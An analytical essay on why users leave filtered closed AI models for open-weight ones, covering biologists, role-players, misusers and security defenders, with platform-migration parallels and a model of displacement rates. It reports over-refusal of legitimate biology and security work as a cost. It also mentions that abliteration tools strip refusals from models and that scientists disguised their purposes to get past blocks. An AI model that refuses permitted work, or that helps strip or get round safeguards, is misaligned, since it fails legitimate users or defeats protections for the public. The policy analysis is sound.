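Biologists often run into safeguards, and some have found it easy to switch to open-weight models. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick tested models on a question from clinical metagenomics, the sequencing of all the DNA in a patient's sample to find an infection. Most of that DNA is human, so laboratories can use saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to burst the human cells and an enzyme to destroy the DNA they release. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to research how this works.

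Four open-weight models answered the prompt. Quick, an expert in the field who wrote the prompt, graded the reports. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their highest effort settings. The older Opus 5, which did not refuse, scored 75%. DeepSeek's report cost $0.05, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's. The pair used the open-weight models through OpenRouter, as their developers had released them. Switching took little technical skill because they didn't need to remove any refusals.

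The comparison used one prompt and one grader, who apparently knew which model had written what, so the ranking means little. It does show that a biologist could immediately get a competent answer elsewhere, and that leaving was unnecessary in this case because Opus 5 would have done the job at a higher price. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in fields that Claude's classifier treats as risky to find a backup model for the tasks it refuses, rather than give up Claude.

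Other biologists went to some trouble to keep using Claude. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report, describes five cases in which working scientists got round Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, which included work on bird flu and relatives of smallpox. Over 30 days Anthropic found about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern, though it could not say whether anyone intended harm. By then several open-weight models would discuss biology freely, so these scientists apparently thought Claude was worth the risk of losing their accounts, or had not looked at the alternatives. The cases cannot show whether staying or leaving is more common, because Anthropic's report would not include scientists who had already moved to a model on a laboratory server.

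### Writers of role-play and adult fiction

Role-play, in which a user and a model act out a story, is one of the main uses of open-weight models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found role-play far more popular than the usual emphasis on productivity would suggest. It made up 52% of tokens sent to open models, compared with 15 to 20% for programming, according to a summary in the research catalogue Empirical Economics of AI.

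Filters on sexual or violent content probably explain some of this, but not all role-play is adult. Long stories also use a lot of tokens, because the software usually sends the earlier conversation back to the model with every turn, so a low price is attractive to anyone who plays for hours. This heavy use also means that 52% of the tokens may come from a much smaller share of the users.

Even if a writer left purely because of a content filter, that would be weak evidence about how strict a frontier safety policy can be. Rules against erotica are separate from the classifiers that guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a provider could drop the rules and keep the classifiers. Role-players may have been among the earliest users to leave closed models over restrictions of any kind, but a stricter biology filter would hardly affect them.

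According to the same summary of the OpenRouter data, the earliest groups of users to adopt a model tended to keep using it, while later groups left at a high rate. The early adopters may have stayed because the model met a need that no previous model had. They could include people with blocked tasks, but also people who had been waiting for a price they could afford.

### People who want to misuse models

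People with harmful plans probably have a strong reason to leave. Effective safeguards block the requests they care about most, and a closed provider can also keep logs, ban them or report them to the police. Leaving has also become easier. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, describes abliteration, a way of altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration once required a senior data scientist, but a free tool called Heretic has automated it.

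The number of modified models is a poor measure of how many people misuse them, because one hobbyist can upload dozens and automation makes each upload easy. NPR's evidence of misuse consists of individual cases, such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. Other uses are legal. Security researchers and the police have reasons to want a model that never refuses. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. Nobody can measure how much of the use on private computers falls into each category.

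Some malicious users stay with closed models. NPR reports that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots despite their safeguards, and a user who can trick a closed model has less need for a weaker open-weight one. Others never used a closed model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the attack is weak evidence about which models hackers choose. If the attackers did start with an open-weight model, they did not switch to it because of a closed provider's safeguards.

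The mix of users who leave may also change over time. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that people who spend years acquiring a dangerous skill usually pick up a profession's ethics along the way, but AI can give the same ability to people without that training. If so, as long as running an unrestricted model takes expertise, a large share of the people who do it will be professionals with some restraint. As hosts and tools like Heretic remove the need for expertise, the users who leave later will be less likely to have that restraint. Skilled criminals are an exception at every stage, and a few can do a great deal of harm.

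### Reasons that adopters give

The most systematic account of why people choose open-weight models is *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. The researchers used software to sort all the forum's discussions between March 2023 and 30 January 2025 into topics, then selected heavily discussed posts from the topics relevant to their questions. One researcher then coded the text for recurring themes.

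Several reasons for adoption have nothing to do with safeguards. One member's work broke when a provider changed its model without notice. Another used models in therapy and needed patients' data to stay on a local machine. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, not counting the hardware, against $400 from the cheapest API. Members also resented filters they saw as paternalistic. They compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut", and liked modified models for horror stories and erotic role-play.

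Members also gave reasons against adoption. The software was hard to install and learn. Open models generally trailed closed ones in overall ability and handled fewer languages well. A data centre was often cheaper than a home computer for heavy workloads. One member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than paying for OpenAI's models.

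The study can show that each reason exists, but not how common it is. Most people who post on a forum about local models have already adopted one, so those who considered it and stayed with ChatGPT are largely missing. Selecting posts with many comments favours subjects that people like to argue about, probably including censorship. The study also excluded posts that concerned only closed models, where some frustrated customers might have explained why they had not left. These limits do not undermine the study's aim, which was to map the range of motives.

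The data also end 17 months before Fable 5 came out. Members were objecting mainly to refusals trained into chatbots and to content rules, so their complaints are weak evidence of how a biologist or a security analyst would respond to the newer classifiers.

### Separating the causes

The surest way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would bring the work back to the closed model.

| Cause | Example | What would bring the work back |
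|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Hugging Face's log analysis | A safeguard that lets the task through |
| Price | The Reddit member with 8 billion tokens to process | A cheaper closed model |
| Privacy | Stagno's work on exploits | A closed model that runs on the customer's own machines |
| Control | The Reddit member whose work broke after an update | A version that the provider promises not to change or withdraw |

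Most cases of exit have more than one cause. Hugging Face tried closed models first, so privacy evidently did not cause its move, but privacy could be a reason to use GLM-5.2 again even if a closed model would not refuse the work. Delangue also cited control, telling Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". If a provider loosened its filter for incident responders, it would remove the original cause of the move but might still not get the work back.

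Safeguards can also cause departures that appear to be about privacy. techtipsy complains that users must show an identity document and give up any special arrangement on data retention to get an exemption from Anthropic's cyber safeguards. An engineer who refused those terms and installed GLM-5.2 might cite privacy in a survey, even though they would not have faced the terms without the safeguards.

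### Finding the marginal leaver

A provider deciding how strict to make a safeguard needs to know about marginal leavers, the users who leave but would have stayed under a slightly looser policy. The cases above don't show who these users are, because Hugging Face would have left under almost any filter that blocked attack code, and the email company would have left even without a filter.

Providers already have some of the data needed to find out which users leave first. They could compare how often a safeguard interrupts each customer with what that customer does over the following months. A simple correlation would be misleading, because customers with many blocked requests also tend to have the skill to leave and may be leaving for other reasons. A policy change, such as Anthropic's loosening of the biology classifier in August 2026, makes a better test. Virology stayed barred, according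 to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), so virologists can serve as a comparison group.

Suppose that 6% of each group stopped sending biology questions each month before the filter was loosened, and that afterwards 3% of general biology users and 5% of virologists did. Changes such as new models and prices affect both groups. Judging by the virologists, they account for one point of the drop in general biology, which leaves two points for the looser filter. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful because virologists probably find it easier to set up another model.

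A provider could get a cleaner answer from an experiment. Anthropic could take a random half of its customers and stop blocking the probably benign requests that its biology classifier blocks as a safety margin, then compare how many customers in each half still send biology questions six months later. It could not reasonably unblock clearly harmful requests, so the experiment would measure lost customers but not the displacement rate.

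Providers' records don't show what users do after they leave, so they can't distinguish a biologist who moved to DeepSeek from one who switched to another closed model or gave up on AI for that task. OpenRouter is better placed to tell, because its customers reach closed and open-weight models through the same account. If Fable 5 refuses a request and the same account sends it to GLM-5.2 a few minutes later, strictness is very likely the cause. Someone would still have to sort a sample of those requests into harmful, dual-use and benign to see what kind of user was leaving. Companies that use the models could supply similar records. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* uses that name for the time an analyst loses when a model refuses and the work has to be done by hand. A security team that logged each refusal and what it did next would have a record of whether it switched to an open-weight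 model.

Even good data from August would probably understate how many users a tightening drives away, because some of those who left in June had since set up an alternative and would have little reason to switch back when the filter loosened. It would also be hard to measure the effect of a tightening directly in early July, when Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. GLM-5.2 had come out in mid-June and Kimi K3 followed in mid-July, so a programmer who left Fable 5 in July may have been avoiding the new classifier or just trying the new models.

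## What happened when users left earlier platforms over their rules?

AI companies have published little about which users leave and why. Social platforms are easier to study from outside, because people post in public and often keep the same username when they move. Researchers have used this to track individual accounts that left Reddit and Twitter. The evidence about earlier AI services is thinner and comes mostly from journalists and the companies themselves.

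### Reddit's bans

Reddit consists of many thousands of forums, called subreddits, which users create and moderate. In June 2015 the company closed several of them under a new anti-harassment policy. The largest was r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed photographs of fat people and had over 150,000 subscribers. In August Reddit closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum.

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's bans of r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. It matched everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum with a user of similar forums whose account was about as old, active and well rated. After the ban, 21.2% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stopped posting anywhere on Reddit, compared with 10.5% of their matches, and they were also slightly more likely than their matches to delete their accounts. Among r/CoonTown's users, the larger difference was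 in deletions, at 21.3% against 13.4%. If no account was counted as both inactive and deleted, the bans drove between 11 and 12 of every 100 users of each forum off Reddit.

Among users who stayed on Reddit, the use of hateful words fell by 91% for those from r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for those from r/CoonTown, relative to matched users. Hateful words did not rise significantly in the other subreddits they moved into. The researchers counted only words that had been typical of the two closed forums, so they would have missed new insults. Some users whose accounts went silent may also have opened new ones.

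Some users left for Voat, a Reddit-like site with looser rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate there, and Voat's versions of the two forums carried on as before. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020), a study of Voat, found that registrations jumped in the summer of 2015 and again in September 2018, when Reddit banned forums about the QAnon conspiracy theory. More than a sixth of the users in one part of its data registered that September. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the 2015 ban worked for Reddit but made these users "someone else's problem". They also guessed, without having measured what happened on Voat, that the ban had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

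*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) follows two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believe their looks will keep them lonely, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most users of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. Leaders of both communities had already discussed leaving. The study compares the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

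They report that daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and that the number of people posting each day fell even more. These figures measure the sudden drop at the time of the move, compared with where the earlier trend was heading. The totals for the whole period give a different impression:

| | r/The_Donald, before | thedonald.win, after | r/Incels, before | incels.co, after |
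|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |

After leaving Reddit, half as many Trump supporters wrote nearly as much in total as the community had before, and an eighth as many incels wrote more. Posting on thedonald.win recovered partly because it jumped in May 2020, probably in response to the killing of George Floyd and the protests that followed. r/Incels had been growing before the ban, so the incels' higher total could still be well below what the forum would have reached on Reddit.

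To check whether higher posting rates on the new sites meant that the move had made members more fanatical, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at people who had kept the same username, 8,651 from The_Donald and 286 from Incels. These users had been unusually heavy posters on Reddit, and they typically posted less after moving, at roughly 57% and 69% of their earlier rates. The new sites were busy for their size because casual members had not followed. The busiest quarter of users cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level, which the researchers consider reassuring. Some of that fall would have happened without a ban, because people picked for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy in the next one.

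The_Donald's users became more hostile after the move. Among posts that mentioned their usual targets, such as "leftists", the share that software rated as severely toxic rose by 42%. Incels showed no significant change. If The_Donald's posts about these targets fell in proportion to all its posts, the community produced about 64% as many severely toxic posts about them just after the move as before (45% of the posts, at 1.42 times the rate). Posting later recovered while the toxic share gradually fell, so it is unclear whether this reduction lasted. A count of toxic posts also does not measure whether any member had become more likely to hurt someone.

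Not everyone who loses a forum looks for one with looser rules. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examined r/exredpill, a subreddit for people trying to leave the anti-feminist communities known as the manosphere. The number of newcomers rose by 174% after Reddit banned r/Braincels and by 32% after it banned r/MGTOW. Some of them may not have come from the banned forums, since a ban also brings publicity.

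Reddit's most widely felt change was commercial. In 2023 it began charging other companies for the access their Reddit-reading apps needed, and several popular apps shut down. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), 78% of the users it observed stayed active on Reddit. Lemmy, a non-commercial alternative, grew from 1,385 active users to about 69,000 within a month, then fell back to around 32,000. Reddit probably gained money, by an estimated $16 million to $18 million a year, because the apps had not shown its advertisements. Many of their users now saw those advertisements, and the users who left had brought in no advertising revenue. An AI company that charges a flat subscription could similarly lose very heavy users without losing money, if they cost more to serve than they pay.

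### Fans who moved again and again

Fans who write stories about existing characters have changed websites many times since the early 1990s, often because of rules on sexual content. For *Moving Across Lands* (2020), Fiesler and Dym interviewed 28 of them and surveyed 1,886 others who had taken part for at least ten years. The story archive FanFiction.net deleted its explicit stories without warning in 2002, and the blogging site LiveJournal deleted many fans' journals without notice in 2007.

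On most sites, the most common reason people gave for leaving was that another site was better. The exception was LiveJournal, where a majority of those who left cited its policies. Fans set up two replacements, partly in response to LiveJournal: Dreamwidth, another blogging site, and Archive of Our Own, a non-profit archive that opened in 2008 and accepts explicit work. FanFiction.net's users had similar complaints but left more slowly. Fiesler and Dym suggest that they lacked a "viable option" until Archive of Our Own opened, six years after the deletions. Of more than 1,500 respondents who had used Archive of Our Own, only three had stopped.

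Fans also waited for one another to move. One interviewee said that friends who refused to leave until their whole network did were playing "static chicken". About 80% of survey respondents had lost touch with people in a migration, and 60% had seen stories or other content disappear. The real losses were probably greater, because fans who gave up the hobby after a move were unlikely to see the survey.

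Tumblr was the main gathering place for many of these fans when they answered the survey in early 2018. It banned adult content that December, too late for Fiesler and Dym to measure who left. The answers do suggest that friendships kept people there. Fans could easily move their explicit stories to Archive of Our Own, but it offered little room for conversation beyond the comments on each story, so their friendships were harder to move. One respondent planned to stay on Tumblr until the community started to leave, and saw no other platform emerging.

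### From Twitter to Mastodon and Bluesky

Elon Musk, who calls himself a "free speech absolutist", bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, fired half its staff and changed its moderation policies. Many of the users who looked for alternatives thought the rules had become too loose and feared more abuse and misinformation. Famulare's complaint about Fable 5 was the opposite, that its rules were too strict.

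Mastodon, the first popular alternative, is a network of independently run servers whose users can follow each other. *Flocking to Mastodon* (Bin Zia, He and colleagues, 2023) traced 136,009 people who had mentioned a Mastodon account on Twitter in the weeks around the takeover. By the end of November 2022, only 2.3% of them had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts. This figure probably understates how many people quit, because it was measured early and misses anyone who left without mentioning a Mastodon account.

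In *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024) studied 7,542 researchers who had added themselves to a public list of academics on Mastodon, and found Twitter accounts for 3,131 of them. In November 2022, 7,505 of the 7,542 posted on Mastodon. By October 2023 the number had fallen to 2,398. About 80% of those with identified Twitter accounts were still posting on Twitter after the year ended. About 40% had kept up both accounts for most of the year, and only 7% had gone quiet or locked their accounts on Twitter while still using Mastodon regularly.

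These academics had moved together deliberately and followed each other closely on Mastodon, but most of them stopped using it because most of their readers had stayed on Twitter. Researchers with many Twitter followers were more likely than others to drop out of Mastodon. Among the information-security specialists, most of whom had gathered on one server devoted to their field, 41% were still active after about eleven months, compared with roughly a quarter of all the academics.

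Bluesky, which works much more like the old Twitter, saw a larger and longer-lasting migration. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) reports that it grew from three million users in February 2024, when it first opened to everyone, to over 25.9 million that December. In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) looked for the Bluesky accounts of 276,431 academics on Twitter, using software that could recognise people who had changed their usernames, and found that 18% had joined by December 2024. The biggest surge followed the US presidential election in November, so many were reacting to politics as well as to Twitter's rules.

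By early 2025, 18.6% of the academics who joined Bluesky had deleted their Twitter accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who had not joined. Only about 3% of all the academics studied had both joined Bluesky and deleted Twitter. Those who joined Bluesky but kept their Twitter accounts were more likely to remain active on Twitter than those who never joined. Heavy Twitter users were the most likely to open a Bluesky account. Quelle and colleagues interpret this as insurance, because people with large audiences had the most to lose if Twitter deteriorated further.

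### Friends who move together

Friends might join a new platform at the same time because they influence each other, or because similar people react to the same news. Bin Zia and colleagues studied users who moved from Twitter to Mastodon and found that only 6% of the accounts a typical mover followed had also moved. That is still many times the share of all Twitter users who moved, so movers were clearly clustered, but either explanation could produce this clustering.

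Quelle and colleagues used a Brazilian court's suspension of Twitter in August 2024 to test whether academics follow their colleagues to a new platform. After the suspension, Brazilian academics rushed to Bluesky. Academics in other countries could still use Twitter, but those who followed several Brazilian colleagues became more likely to join Bluesky than those who followed none. The two groups had been joining at similar rates before the suspension, so the Brazilians' departure probably caused the difference.

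To see whether this held more generally, the researchers compared people who had just seen a contact join with similar people who had not. A contact's move roughly doubled the chance that someone would join the next day, and the effect was mostly gone within a week. Simple comparisons had greatly overstated friends' influence because they counted similarity between friends as influence.

Network theories usually predict that people will take a step requiring sacrifice only after several friends have done so, which researchers call complex contagion. In simple contagion, each friend's move independently raises the chance that a person will follow, much as each contact with an infected person raises the chance of catching a cold. Quelle and colleagues attribute 64% of the moves to Bluesky to simple contagion, 32% to outside shocks such as the election, and less than 4% to complex contagion.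 The exact shares depend on the simulations they used to train their classifying software. They argue that one friend's example was enough because people gave up very little by joining Bluesky as long as they could keep Twitter.

Academics who found more of their old contacts on their first day on Bluesky stayed longer and posted more. The researchers did not assign contacts at random, so some of this may be because keen users both look for old contacts and keep posting. But the pattern fits Wang and colleagues' finding that people with large Twitter followings, who had the most to rebuild, drifted away from Mastodon.

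### AI Dungeon and NovelAI

The first well-documented move from a filtered closed model to an open-weight one took place in April 2021. The start-up Latitude relied on OpenAI's GPT-3 to run AI Dungeon, a game in which a player and a language model write an adventure together. Some players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit them. In *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it agreed with the ban but had to choose quickly between writing its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked ordinary sex scenes and fantasy violence.

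Latitude wrote its own filter, which worked badly. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, according to a Wired report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The filter also banned some people by mistake, and Latitude's staff began to read private stories that it flagged. The model itself had written some of the offending text, because both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's model contained unsafe material.

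No one published a count of the players who left AI Dungeon. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that the game's rating on Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. But players were trying to lower the score, so it is better evidence of their anger than of how many left. The same reporter watched the chat server of a new competitor, NovelAI, grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before NovelAI had a product. CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosted NovelAI, later reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers after about three months.

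CoreWeave was advertising its own services, and not all of those users had come from AI Dungeon. Even if they had, they would have been a small minority of everyone who had tried the game, which was more than a million people within six weeks of its launch. Many of that million had presumably stopped playing by 2021, though, so the share of active players who left may have been much higher.

NovelAI ran on open-weight models, first GPT-Neo and later GPT-J. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. NovelAI trained it further on novels and short stories, but users still accepted a much smaller model in exchange for fewer restrictions. They could bring their old stories with them, which removed one of the biggest obstacles to leaving. NovelAI's looser rules and its promise to encrypt stories appealed to people who objected to the filter, people who objected to strangers reading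 their work, and people who wanted the content that OpenAI had banned. The figures don't separate these groups, so we can't tell from them how much of the abusive writing moved elsewhere.

AI Dungeon survived by changing its moderation and its AI providers. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes an early fallback system in which the game's developer, Latitude, used its own model for requests that tripped OpenAI's filter. Responses were slower, but players could continue. Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. It later switched its main AI provider and stopped depending on any single one.

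Latitude had therefore left too, moving its main business, and a community of players with it, away from OpenAI. Players who stayed with AI Dungeon ended up with looser rules and a different supplier without doing anything. A closed provider that sells through other companies may see few individual users leave, then lose thousands at once when one of those companies switches.

### Replika

Many users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had romantic or sexual conversations with it until February 2023, when it began refusing such conversations. An Italian regulator had just ordered the developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data because the app did not check users' ages. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* reports that Luka did not warn users and that some paying customers received refunds. A man interviewed in Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*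 (2023) had talked to the same character for three years and regarded it as his wife.

There is no reliable count of how many people left Replika. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes users who mourned their "lobotomized" companions, looked for alternatives or demanded a reversal. In March Luka gave in to some of them by letting customers who had joined before 1 February, but not later ones, switch back to the earlier version, according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

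The split made commercial sense. A new customer who wanted an erotic chatbot could choose another one and lose nothing, but a long-standing user who left Replika would lose a particular character and a shared history that no competitor could offer. That attachment gave users a reason to complain instead of leaving, and it also made them angrier about the change. Users showed the same kind of attachment in the later campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o.

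### From ChatGPT to Claude

In early 2026 many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude, another closed chatbot, over a policy that did not restrict their own use. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said included safeguards. *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Claude then overtook ChatGPT as the top free app on Apple's US chart. Anthropic's free users had grown by more than 60% since January, and its paying subscribers had more than doubled that year.

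These numbers don't fully support the title's claim. They count people who came to Claude, some of whom may have kept ChatGPT or never used it. Download charts also reflect publicity, and Anthropic got a lot of it that month. But the users who explained their move cited political and ethical reasons, and they were willing to accept a free plan with tighter message limits than ChatGPT's. Andrews adds that they could bring their chat histories, so they lost less by moving than earlier users would have.

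As with Twitter, some users left because a company's rules seemed too permissive. This doesn't show that people like having their own requests refused, because hardly any of them can have wanted to run a surveillance programme. Anthropic's restriction limited someone they distrusted and didn't affect their own use. A biology filter that blocks a nurse's question about ovarian cancer does affect the user's own work. A provider may therefore gain customers by restricting what governments and armies can do with its model, and lose others by restricting everyday work.

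### Why a model should be easier to leave than a network

People use a social network because other people are on it. Suppose having all of one's contacts on one site is worth w, a share m of them have already moved to a new site, and the new site's other features are worth q more than the old one's. The old site offers w × (1 − m) and the new one w × m + q, so a user who has to choose one moves when q is greater than w × (1 − 2m). If w is 10 and q is 2, the user waits until more than 40% of their contacts have moved. If everyone waits for that, nobody moves, even though they would all be better off if everyone did.

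For most uses of a language model, w is close to zero, because DeepSeek answers a question equally well whether or not the user's friends have an account. The user can leave as soon as the new model is better by enough to make switching worthwhile, without persuading anyone else to move. So the small number of people who quit Reddit and Twitter altogether shouldn't reassure AI companies much, since many who stayed did so because other users were there.

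The difference is smaller for partial exit. A person who keeps both Twitter and Bluesky loses no contacts, so the new account only has to be worth the effort of maintaining it. Most of the academics avoided the problem this way. Using two AI models takes even less effort, because neither has an audience to keep up with. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern as on Twitter, with many people adding a second model and few cancelling the first.

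AI users still depend on each other in some ways. AI Dungeon's players had shared more than 70,000 scenarios with each other, and the users who left gathered on NovelAI's chat server, where they could talk directly to its developers. The first person in a laboratory to use an open-weight model can show colleagues how to set it up and how well it works. People may therefore leave closed models in clusters, though they would be following advice rather than trying to stay together.

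An alternative is also much easier to find now. Fans waited six years between FanFiction.net's deletions and the opening of Archive of Our Own, and the Reddit communities had to build their own websites. NovelAI had a working prototype two days after its team came together, because someone else had already trained the model and published the weights. Dissatisfied users today can find an alternative in less time than that.

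The comparison is least reassuring about harm. Reddit's bans weakened the two communities that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied partly by cutting them off from new members. After The_Donald moved to a fringe website, where recruiting is harder, it attracted about 30% fewer newcomers a day. Someone who wants a model to write malicious code needs no audience or recruits, and an open-weight model works just as well however few people use it. The bans therefore give little reason to expect a low displacement rate for AI safeguards.

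## How strict can a closed provider be before exit defeats the policy?

To judge whether its safeguards still work when users can leave, a closed provider has to estimate how many misusers would leave and how much they could do with a downloaded model. It also has to estimate how many ordinary customers it would lose.

### When a user is better off leaving

A user gains by leaving when the open-weight model's value to them, minus the burden of switching, is greater than the closed model's value under the policy. The scores in this example are invented, and 100 is the closed model's value with no safety policy.

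A defender at a hospital network analyses malware. The closed model refuses most of that work, which cuts its value to the defender from 100 to 40. An open-weight model would be worth 70, or 60 after subtracting 10 for switching, so the defender switches. The same safeguards barely affect an office worker who writes letters and summarises reports, and the closed model is still worth 98 to them. The open-weight model would be worth 80 to the office worker, or 65 after subtracting 15 for switching, so the office worker stays.

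The defender leaves and the office worker stays because the policy takes 60 points from the defender and only 2 from the office worker. The defender would tolerate a slightly larger loss before leaving, 40 points compared with 35. A provider whose customers are mostly office workers can therefore be very strict about malware and lose few customers, as long as its filters rarely flag letters and reports by mistake.

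A rival closed model may set a tighter limit. If another company's chatbot were worth 97 points to the office worker and switching took only 5 points off that value, they would leave once the safeguards took away more than 8 points.

For every point open-weight models gain, the loss these users will accept falls by one point. A better closed model raises the acceptable loss, but it helps less when a user's work is blocked, so a provider cannot easily win such users back by improving the model. Suppose a new closed model would be worth 130 to the defender without safeguards. If the safeguards still remove 60% of that, the defender gets 52, and the open-weight model at 60 is still the better choice.

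### How much harm moves with the misusers

The displacement rate is the share of a policy's intended benefit that exit undoes. It depends on four numbers: the share of misusers who leave because of the policy (e), and the rates at which misusers succeed with a lenient closed model (ql), a strict closed model (qs) and an open-weight model (qo).

If nobody could leave, the policy would lower the success rate from ql to qs. But the people who leave succeed at the rate qo instead of qs, which gives back e × (qo − qs) of the reduction. So:

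displacement rate = e × (qo − qs) / (ql − qs)

In another example with invented figures, misusers make 1,000 attempts. With a lenient closed model, 30% succeed, or 300. A strict model cuts that to 5%, or 50, if everyone stays. If 40% of the misusers leave for an open-weight model with which 20% of attempts succeed, their 400 attempts produce 80 successes and the remaining 600 produce 30, for a total of 110. The policy prevents 250 successes without exit and 190 with it. The difference of 60 is 24% of 250, so the displacement rate is 24%.

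Exit cancels the whole gain, a displacement rate of 100%, only if the open-weight model serves misusers at least as well as the lenient closed model would have. If every misuser leaves, this happens when the two models succeed equally often. If only 40% leave, the open-weight model would have to succeed 67.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the lenient closed one. As long as the open-weight model is no better than the lenient closed model, the displacement rate cannot be higher than the share of misusers who leave.

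This version of the formula treats everyone as equally able, which is probably wrong because skill makes switching easier. Suppose the 400 leavers are experts who would succeed 45% of the time with a lenient closed model and 35% of the time with an open-weight one, while the other 600 would succeed 20% of the time with the lenient model. The strict model would hold either group to 5%. The policy now reduces successes from 300 to only 170, and the displacement rate has doubled to 48%. A provider that counted only how many misusers left would miss this increase.

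### When a stricter filter does more harm

Each tightening of the policy lowers qs but also raises e, because more people leave. This table continues the invented example of 1,000 attempts, with qo fixed at 20%.

| Policy | Success rate of those who stay | Share who leave | Successes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% | 300 |
| Moderate | 10% | 20% | 120 |
| Strict | 5% | 40% | 110 |
| Very strict | 2% | 60% | 128 |

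The very strict policy allows 18 more successes than the strict one. It lowers the success rate of the misusers who stay by three percentage points, but it drives another 200 to an open-weight model, where they succeed a fifth of the time. All three policies are still far better than none, so the example does not support dropping safeguards altogether.

The turning point depends on how quickly e rises with strictness, which a provider cannot measure from its own records because they don't show where users go when they leave. It also depends on the kind of misuse, since strictness is safest for tasks where open-weight models are weakest. If no open-weight model can help with a task, qo is close to zero, and driving misusers out does almost no harm.

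### What a misuser finds after leaving

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish running the cyber benchmark. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on these tasks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because a slightly weaker model that never refuses may be more dangerous than a stronger one that usually does.

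CAISI got more mixed results from the same model. It wrote 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). But the model never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit. Attackers can leave out their purpose, so the exploit tasks probably better reflect what they would experience. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

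If a model doesn't refuse, its ability limits what misusers can do with it. ExploitBench, a public test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, measures how far a model gets in attacking flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. When CAISI ran it, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with its provider's external safeguards switched off, so it is a fair stand-in for a lenient closed model. Suppose, very roughly, that misusers succeeded at these rates and that a strict closed model held them to 5%. The displacement rate would then be 46% if every misuser moved to GLM-5.2. It would rise to 76% if they moved instead to Kimi K3, which came out a month later and scored 32% in CAISI's tests.

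Benchmark scores do not measure crime rates, and newer closed models had raised ql in the meantime. Still, the calculation shows how quickly displacement can grow when a provider keeps its policy fixed while open-weight models improve.

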